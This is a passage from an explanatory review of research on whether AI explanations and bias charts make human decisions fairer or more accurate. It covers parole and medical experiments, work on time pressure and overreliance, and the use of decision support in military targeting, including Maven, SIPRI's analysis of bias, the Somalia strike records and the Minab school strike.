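Half of the 48 American participants were Black and half were white, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Besides the gaps in false positive rates, the researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between male and female candidates, and between Black and white ones, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. A decision counted as accurate if the participant denied parole to someone who later reoffended or granted it to someone who did not. The average accuracy gap by race fell from 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone to 16.7 with AI recommendations and 11.1 when they also saw the chart. The gap by sex fell from 24.5 to 17.2 and then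 to 11.0, although the charts concerned only race.

The experiment was carefully done. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions, so practice is unlikely to explain the improvement. They corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. They also removed the link between race and criminal history in the COMPAS records by giving each history to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, with new names, ages and photographs. Differences in criminal history therefore could not explain why a participant treated the groups differently.

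But the AI in this experiment was unbiased. The researchers arranged its recommendations to be right for half of the candidates in every group, so they were no more useful than tossing a coin. A random-number generator produced the bias charts, half of which showed high bias and half low. Participants therefore could not have made fairer decisions by correcting for bias in the recommendations. At best, the charts reminded people to watch their own prejudices. Daish and colleagues say they do not know why the decisions became fairer.

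People did not become noticeably more sceptical of the AI either. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, which is not a significant difference. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, rating its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without the chart.

### How much of the improvement could be chance?

Participants judged 8 candidates on their own, 16 with recommendations, and 32 with both recommendations and charts. The false positive rate for each group is therefore based on only 2, 4 or 8 decisions, so chance could account for most of the fall in the racial gap in those rates. The accuracy gaps are based on 4, 8 or 16 decisions per group, which is still few.

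Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common measures of the gap between groups are too large on average, especially when groups are small. This happens because random errors can raise or lower a group's score, and a measure that ignores direction counts both as a gap. In one set of census records, differences between groups looked statistically significant until the researchers corrected for this overestimate.

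The same reasoning makes it possible to work out what gaps Daish and colleagues should have found if nobody was biased. The calculation that follows is this reference's own. Average accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, so imagine a participant who has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, whatever their race or sex. The chance of being right about exactly k out of n candidates in a group is

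P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and the average gap between two groups of n is

Σ P(j) × P(k) × |j − k| / n

where the sum runs over every combination of j right answers in one group and k in the other. For someone deciding alone, n is 4 and the possible gaps are as follows.

| Gap in accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 28.0% |
| 25 points | 44.2% |
| 50 points | 21.3% |
| 75 points | 5.8% |
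| 100 points | 0.7% |

An unbiased person would therefore show some gap 72% of the time, and the average gap would be 26.7 points. The third column below shows the results of the same calculation for groups of 8 and 16, next to the gaps that Daish and colleagues observed.

| Condition | Decisions per group | Gap from chance alone | Observed, by sex | Observed, by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
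| With recommendations | 8 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| With recommendations and charts | 16 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Every observed gap is no larger than chance alone would produce. If the gaps were due to chance alone, they would fall by 13.0 points between the first condition and the last. The observed gap fell by 13.5 points for sex and 15.5 for race. With 48 participants, the margin of error on each observed fall is about 7 points, so there is no sign of any effect beyond that of judging more candidates. Among people deciding alone, the racial gaps had a standard deviation of 22.1 points, which also matches the calculation for chance.

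Gaps can be smaller than the simple calculation of chance predicts because it ignores that each group contained equal numbers of people who reoffended and people who did not. A participant who granted parole to everyone would be right about exactly half of each group and show no gap. Any tendency to be lenient or harsh therefore spreads right answers more evenly between the groups than independent guessing would.

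The arithmetic is hard to reconcile with the simulation that Daish and colleagues ran beforehand, in which the effect of the unequal numbers was "non-significant". They report no simulated gaps to compare with the observed ones. If 48 unbiased people did this experiment, the expected fall of 13 points would be nearly four times its standard error, and the result would usually be significant in an ordinary test.

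The other favourable result has a similar weakness. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the charts, although overall accuracy did not change. But half the candidates reoffended and about 60% of all decisions were right, so more than half of all denials must have been correct in every condition. The average could still be 45% if the calculation gave a zero to some participants because they denied parole to nobody in a group, which happens more often when a group has only four people, but this explanation has not been established.

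We can't tell from this experiment whether bias charts work, but a fairly small change would make it much more informative. The researchers could give people the same number of cases in every condition, or compare the 8 decisions that each person made alone with 8 drawn from the 32. They could also keep the direction of each gap, so that chance differences in favour of one group cancel out those in favour of the other. They ignored direction because real prejudices could cancel out too, if some participants favoured Black candidates and others white ones. Lum and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the variation that chance would cause from the variation observed. When people decided alone, the average squared racial gap was about 1,190, and chance would produce 1,200, which is enough to account for all of it.

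### How much do explanations add to advice in general?

If explanations helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, fairness would improve without any trade-off between groups. Far more researchers have studied whether explanations do this than have studied fairness. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people made choices that could be scored as right or wrong, such as whether a review was genuine or a patient was ill.

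People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). But most of that improvement came from the advice. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16) than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation, in a comparison covering about 7,700 participants. With a difference that small, a random person who received explanations would be more accurate than a random person who received only advice about 52.5% of the time, against 50% if explanations made no difference.

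In the experiment with biographies, an effect of that size would raise accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, since accuracy had a standard deviation of about 13 points. That is one more correct decision in about 85.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate, because explanations seemed to help less in studies with fewer flaws. Haag graded each study for flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result, such as failing to describe how it assigned people to groups.

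| Risk of a distorted result | Benefit of explanations over advice alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| High | 0.28 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. There is little sign that the average is near zero because large benefits in some settings cancelled out harm in others. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average barely changed (0.10).

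The analysis has gaps that matter for biased models. It left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as they did in Daish and colleagues' study. It also did not separate studies by how good the AI's advice was, because too few of them reported the necessary figures. Explanations might help more when the advice is often wrong, although the trial with clinicians gives little support for that. Haag also measured only accuracy, so the average would not show a change like the one with the biographies, where gendered words halved the gap between female and male professors while accuracy stayed almost the same.

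## What changes when there is little time to decide?

A doctor treating a badly injured child may have a minute or two to decide whether to give a blood transfusion, and an officer reviewing a proposed target may have less. Reading an explanation of a system's advice takes some of that time, which is worthwhile if it makes it quicker to tell whether the advice is right. Otherwise, they will do better to accept the advice without reading the explanation, or to ignore the advice and do the task alone.

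### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

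In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance. A route written in words ("left, up, right") did no better than the suggestion alone, probably because it was tedious to follow. When the drawn route was coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

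Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice as a weighing of costs and benefits, which a simple formula can illustrate. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that checking the explanation reveals the mistake, and L the harm of a mistake, expressed as the amount of time it would be worth spending to avoid it. Checking is better than accepting the advice if it takes less time than

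p × d × L

If the advice is wrong 20% of the time, the explanation reveals half of the mistakes, and avoiding a mistake is worth ten minutes, then checking the explanation is worth up to 60 seconds. If the explanation reveals only one mistake in twenty, checking it is worth up to 6 seconds. When patients are waiting, each second is more valuable, so avoiding a mistake is worth fewer minutes and there is less time for checking.

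Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because people can check whether a route crosses a wall. Explanations of diagnoses and loan decisions rarely show so clearly whether the answer is right. As in the experiment with biographies, someone can learn that a model relied on gender and still not know whether its answer about a particular woman is right.

The same calculation shows how minorities can lose out. Suppose the advice is wrong for 5% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total and for 25% of the rest, or 7% of patients overall. If the explanation reveals half of the mistakes and avoiding one is worth ten minutes, checking is worth 15 seconds for a patient in the majority, 75 seconds for one in the minority and 21 seconds on average. A doctor who knows only the overall error rate could reasonably skip an explanation that takes 30 seconds to check, even for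 minority patients, for whom checking would be worth the time.

People do seem to follow general rules of this kind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* that users rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead develop rules of thumb about when to follow the AI.

### A budget for one minute

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists a short description of each patient, at least one scan, and in most cases advice from a language model. The radiologists had no time limit. The table shows what would happen if they had one minute per patient and read 240 words a minute, a typical adult speed.

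| Text to read | Average length | Reading time | Time left for the scan and the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient description only | 55 words | 14 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Description, plus a diagnosis with little or no explanation | 55 + 63 words | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Description, plus step-by-step reasoning | 55 + 189 words | 61 seconds | None |
| Description, plus five possible diagnoses with reasons | 55 + 209 words | 66 seconds | None |

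A chart or heat map is quicker to look at, but someone still has to work out what it means. Looking for bias takes far longer, because detecting a gap like the one in the loan experiment requires nearly 200 cases. At a minute each, they would take more than three hours.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

In an experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants needed no medical knowledge. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, and participants could check this explanation against the rules.

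Some participants saw the recommendation and explanation immediately, some saw them only after giving a first answer, and others had no help. The main experiment had 316 participants, some of whom had a timer set to 60 seconds per alien. When the time ran out, the timer's numbers turned red, but participants could continue. Those who had given a first answer had another 20 seconds to revise it.

The table shows each result without the timer and then with it. Accuracy gives half credit for the second-best medicine, and overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

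| Help | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When advice came first, the timer significantly increased overreliance (p = 0.008). Among people with the timer, those who saw the advice first were faster but overrelied on it more often than those who answered before seeing it. The two groups were about equally accurate. At these speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with advice first and 22 with advice second. A hospital that measured only speed and accuracy would therefore show the advice first.

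The cost of that choice may fall mainly on one group. If people follow wrong advice equally often for everyone, then

gap in errors taken from the AI = overreliance × gap in the AI's error rates

Suppose an AI is wrong for 10% of group A and 40% of group B. If overreliance is 41%, meaning that users follow 41% of the wrong advice, they adopt wrong advice for 4.1% of group A and 16.4% of group B, a gap of 12.3 percentage points. If overreliance is 59%, the gap grows to 17.7 points, although users treat the two groups the same.

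Swaroop and colleagues did not measure such a gap. Their experiment also cannot show whether the explanations reduced or increased overreliance, because everyone who received advice received an explanation with it.

### Explanations under a deadline

The closest test of how explanations work under time pressure is *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), in which 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, people do little better than chance at this task. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice, which was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanations, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT justified the advice. For a third of the reviews, participants earned their bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

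Without a deadline, the ChatGPT paragraphs helped people both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice. The deadline removed this benefit. People became less likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. They took about 20 seconds on average, so many of them rushed when they still had time. The paragraphs were also poor evidence of whether the advice was right, because ChatGPT could justify either answer.

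An explanation can also save time without reducing overreliance. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce the errors caused by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. But people finished faster and were often more accurate overall. Both results are possible if explanations make people more willing to accept advice that is usually right. That willingness would do harm in decisions about a group for which the system is often wrong.

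Time pressure can affect experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate, example images and markings on the cells it had detected. In half the cases they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance a participant moved from their unaided estimate by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate.

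The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but it introduced more errors than it corrected at the 25% threshold, which matters for deciding whether a sample is suitable for a DNA test. Correct advice moved a participant from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side in 29 cases, while wrong advice did the reverse in 38. These harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown (19 cases each), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference may be due to chance.

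Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases reliance on external tools. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI, calls the evidence for this effect robust. Rosbach and colleagues call the evidence mixed and cite work that found less reliance in urgent situations.

Whether people see a prediction before or after making their own decision may explain some of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with apparently opposite results. In one, people saw a prediction first, and having less time made them less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In the other, people decided first, and having less time made them less likely to change their decision after seeing advice. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to whichever came first, the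 prediction or their own decision.

If this is right, showing advice first lets a model's bias through, while asking for the person's judgement first protects against that but gives more weight to the person's own prejudices. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which time pressure amplified implicit racial bias, so a first judgement made in a hurry may be more biased.

### High stakes without a deadline

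Urgent decisions often have serious consequences, but high stakes could make people more careful rather than less. To study stakes separately from time pressure, *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) asked people to diagnose a bone disease in invented creatures made of blocks. They diagnosed 40 images alone and then again with recommendations from an AI that gave no explanations. Twelve of the recommendations were wrong.

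In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and they expected £4.50, with a threshold of 90%. People in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with the AI's help, but they were no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. Johnson had expected higher stakes to improve accuracy and reduce overreliance. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, but higher stakes weakened or even reversed that pattern.

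This evidence is weak. Only 52 people remained in the analysis, 24 with low stakes and 28 with high. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept 42% of their correct answers with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Johnson reports the difference in time as significant, with an effect size of 0.44 standard deviations, but an effect of that size in such small groups would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher.

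Other experiments had mixed results. Overreliance fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents. But when Haduong and Smith threatened to deduct 80 cents for each wrong answer, people spent 40% longer on their first judgement and were hardly more accurate. Extra effort may help mainly when people have a good way to check the advice, as they did in the mazes. Someone who is unsure how to diagnose a creature made of blocks can think for longer and still defer to the AI.

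### Recommendations in a medical emergency

Mastrianni and colleagues studied how 35 doctors and other senior medical staff from six American health systems made decisions under time pressure. Each participant listened to reports on 12 injured children, drawn from real cases. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery before a countdown ended, 30 seconds after the report. In some cases they had no support. In others, a display organized the information as it arrived and highlighted abnormal findings. In the rest, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end of the report. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

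The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with organized information and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with organized information alone, which was not a significant improvement over no support (0.79 to 1.98). But the two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations helped.

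Another reason for doubt is that in about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician had moved on to the next case before it appeared. A correct recommendation led a clinician to replace a wrong answer with a right one in only 15 of 306 decisions. Final answers given while the report was still playing were right 64% of the time if a recommendation was coming and 55% if it wasn't, although the displays were identical up to that point. Part of this difference arises because clinicians who later changed their answers no longer counted as having answered early, and some of it may be chance.

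Clinicians often gave their first answer before hearing the results of the physical examination, so a warning that the model makes more errors for one group may come too late if it arrives with the final recommendation. Clinicians also may not want this warning on the screen. In a survey of 19 doctors carried out to design the display, 15 wanted to see the patient information that the model used, but only three wanted details of its performance, where the warning would probably appear.

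### What experts gain when they have time

The 101 radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had no time limit, so they could read long explanations from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no support (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses.

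In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. When they saw a list of five diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. The step-by-step reasoning was therefore safer than the list, but not clearly better than no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, which these figures only partly support.

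The advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit, but the researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

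In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations changed how much people relied on an AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. People were best at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones when they saw no explanation.

### Nobody has measured the effect on bias

The experiments in this section measured errors, speed or reliance, and none reports a gap between groups. The experiments on loans, biographies and Airbnb listings measured such gaps but did not vary how much time people had. The American trial of heat maps combined explanations with deliberately biased models, but did not test time pressure or report a gap between groups. No published experiment appears to combine time pressure, a biased model and a comparison of decisions with and without explanations. Claims that explanations make urgent decisions fairer or less fair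 are therefore guesses based on separate pieces of evidence.

A basic experiment on time pressure and bias would be feasible. In the example where the AI is wrong for 10% of group A and 40% of group B, time pressure widens the gap in adopted errors between the groups by 5.4 percentage points. A standard test would need roughly 4,400 decisions to detect this, or 110 people making 40 each, if the decisions were independent. Testing whether explanations could halve the effect would take about 16 times as many decisions, which may be one reason nobody has done it.

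### Explaining before and after the decision

If there is no time to use explanations during a decision, people can still use them beforehand, when they design the system or train its users, or afterwards, when they review what happened.

Before anyone relies on a model, developers can use explanations to look for shortcuts and can test it on different groups. They can then build what they learn into the system. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the help to the user and the task, since some people consistently rely on advice more than others. Among the people most prone to overreliance, accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered before seeing it. A designer could likewise ask users for their own judgement first when a model is known to be unreliable for a patient's group. But answering first took 14 seconds longer on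 average in the puzzles, and in an emergency that delay would affect patients whom the model already serves badly.

Training could improve the rules of thumb that people use when they are too busy to check. For example, a doctor might learn that a model often misses heart failure in women, and look more carefully at those cases without reading an explanation each time. The training would need to include time pressure, because a user who handles advice well in a calm classroom may handle it differently in an emergency room. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people alternated between shifts with and without a timer. How much they overrelied on the AI in a first shift without a timer did not predict what they did later, although this result comes from only 41 people. Those who had worked with a timer also kept working quickly after it was gone.

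Later reviewers have time to compare hundreds of decisions, run paired-input tests and ask why the advice failed more often for one group. To do this, they need a record of the advice, when it appeared, what the doctor had decided by then and what happened to the patient. Without the times, they could not tell a doctor who followed a biased recommendation from one who had made the same mistake before seeing it.

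## What can explanations do about bias in military targeting?

Armed forces use decision support systems to find and rank possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack. One of the best known is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, Maven combines live data from drones, radar, satellites and text on one display. Its algorithms detect people and vehicles in video, analyse patterns of daily movement and track targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon also used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026.

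People can review the output at several points. According to a CNN investigation reported by the Turkish news site Harici, a target could go on the list for the strikes on Iran only if a senior officer approved it. Other steps need less human involvement. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir's software can connect a sensor to a weapon once a person has approved the target. In trials, a soldier gave this approval on a phone or tablet.

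Shabibi describes an early case from 2019, when American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. Nothing suggests that the software was wrong about the vehicle. A heat map would have correctly highlighted it without showing who was inside.

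Explanations also tend to cover one algorithm at a time. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes targeting systems as chains of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another. Suppose one program wrongly labels a building as a naval base and another ranks naval bases by importance. Even a perfect explanation of the ranking will give "naval base" as the reason, without showing that the label is wrong.

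### Civilians mistaken for fighters

In February 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases of biased targeting. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* draws on that workshop, interviews and earlier research. It concludes that bias can harm people by causing a system to label civilians as lawful targets or to miss people whom the law protects. These are reasoned predictions, not measurements of how often deployed systems make such mistakes.

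Mislabelling is most likely when fighters don't wear uniforms, because the system has to infer who they are from how they behave. SIPRI gives the example of a system trained on data that describe the enemy as groups of young men carrying weapons. It might label men as fighters when they are hunting or firing guns at a celebration.

An explanation could help here. If it listed "group of men" and "rifles" as the main reasons, a reviewer could check whether there was a wedding that day. But the reviewer would already have to know that people in the area fire guns at weddings, because the explanation wouldn't include that.

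An explanation also doesn't show how many civilians share the trait. SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers often use them. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 civilians and 100 fighters, and 80 of the fighters in each use prepaid phone cards. So do 5% of civilians in the first district and 40% in the second, where many migrant workers live.

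| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with prepaid phones | 80 | 80 |
| Civilians with prepaid phones | 500 | 4,000 |
| Share of people with prepaid phones who are fighters | 14% | 2% |

A system that relied on this sign alone would wrongly flag civilians eight times as often in the second district, but a reviewer would see the same explanation, "prepaid phone", in both districts. Real systems combine several signs, which should reduce the number of civilians flagged. The reduction is smaller if civilians who show one sign tend to show the others, as they would if migrant workers also tended to travel in groups of men.

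### People the system never detects

Before an attack, commanders have to estimate how many civilians it might harm. SIPRI warns that a system trained on images without people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them, which would make the estimate too low. An explanation method can account for an output, but a missed person produces none. If a system detects four people in a courtyard and misses a fifth in a wheelchair, a heat map will highlight the four and leave the fifth looking like part of the background. A reviewer might spot the fifth person in the original image, but highlighting only the others could make this less likely.

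Explanations are more useful when the system estimates the number of civilians indirectly. In another of SIPRI's examples, a system uses phone activity as a sign that civilians are present, so it overlooks people with little access to phones. If the explanation shows that the estimate is based on phone activity, a reviewer can at least ask who in the area has no phone, though the explanation won't show how many such people there are.

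The number of people a system misses can also grow during a war without any change to the model. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% during a conflict. Suppose a system detects 95% of people without disabilities and 40% of people with them. It would miss about 14 of every 100 civilians in peacetime and about 22 during the conflict. The 40% figure is probably too low, since many disabilities don't affect how a person looks from the air. An explanation of a single estimate would not show that the population had changed since training.

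### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. SIPRI argues that people who act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or taking further steps to verify the target breach the duty to take precautions. Negligence may be enough for a breach, even without intent to harm. The same law also bans discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits, but lawyers disagree about whether this ban covers the choice of targets.

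SIPRI recommends several layers of verification, including checks against other sources. An explanation comes from the same model and data as the recommendation, so it is not another source. For example, if the system relied on an old satellite image, the explanation will rely on it too.

SIPRI warns that the speed and number of recommendations could make verification "largely procedural or symbolic", and that automation bias could discourage people from checking. Bruun and Bo repeat the concern about speed on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which sent experts to the workshop, arguing that faster systems leave users little or no time to spot and correct bias. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, said in an interview quoted by MyJoyOnline that people who hand over their critical thinking to software "just become reliant on the software". Experiments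 on time pressure give some support to these concerns, but none involved military targeting.

The number of targets in the Iran war did not by itself make proper verification impossible. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If each target took two hours to check, about 85 people working eight-hour days could keep up, and the American military could easily assign that many. Recommendations that commanders rejected would add to the work, and the first days were busier than average. Proper verification depends on how many people the military assigns and whether commanders wait for them to finish.

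Even on a well-staffed team, each reviewer would see too few targets to notice that the system flagged one group too often. SIPRI suggests training reviewers to detect bias, but leaves open whether this is too much to expect of people in a fast-moving operation.

### Secrecy and missing ground truth

To measure whether a system wrongly flags one group more often than another, an armed force needs to know which people were fighters. A parole board can at least look up who was later arrested, though those records are flawed. After an air strike, there may be no reliable record. In the case of the vehicle in Syria, the American military rejected Barakat's account and never released the results of a second review. The armed force is also unlikely to investigate everyone its system did not flag.

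Wrong records of who was a fighter can distort a model, just as biased arrest records can. If a military records a dead civilian as a fighter and later trains a system on that record, explanations may present the civilian's traits as reasons to suspect others who share them.

Secrecy makes outside checks harder still. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, said Maven had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been used in these strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Without a record of which strikes used AI, investigators can't compare them with strikes that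 didn't, let alone study what the system displayed to its users.

Companies also keep secrets. Some of the government representatives SIPRI consulted said they would never buy a system without seeing its training data, but SIPRI could not tell how many states share this view. A buyer could learn more about who is missing from the training data by examining it than by reading an explanation, for instance by searching the images for people in wheelchairs.

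### The case for these systems

People also misidentify civilians without software. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that unconscious assumptions led armed forces to disastrous decisions long before AI. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how civilians come to harm and which problems AI might solve. In one incident, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. Software that compared the two locations could in principle have caught this mistake.

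Supporters also argue that better information protects civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". This is plausible for some kinds of mistake. If useful information is in a database that nobody opens, a system that combines data sources may well help.

However, fewer mistakes overall would not prove that a system was unbiased. Suppose 90% of civilians belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority. Analysts working alone misidentify 4% of each group. With a new system, they misidentify 1% of the majority and 10% of the minority. The overall rate falls from 4% to 1.9%, but the rate for the minority more than doubles. Some commanders would accept a higher rate for the minority in exchange for fewer mistakes overall, but they should know that they are making that choice.

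### Somalia before and after Maven

There is little evidence on whether Maven reduces mistakes. Shabibi examined Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of the investigation that The Intercept published. Deaths per strike are calculated from these figures.

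| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to just over one in five, but this rise could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3).

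More strikes could still be an effect of AI, since one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster. But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government relaxed a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without AI.

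It is unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven. According to an article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. If it stayed disconnected for long, we can learn little about AI from the comparison. Shabibi is right that these records provide no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they don't establish that it increased harm either. The published totals also don't compare ethnic or other groups of civilians, so they are not evidence of bias.

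### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have led to the mistake.

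The military had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen in unconnected systems, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that intelligence officers are supposed to check old targeting data against newer images or other data. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

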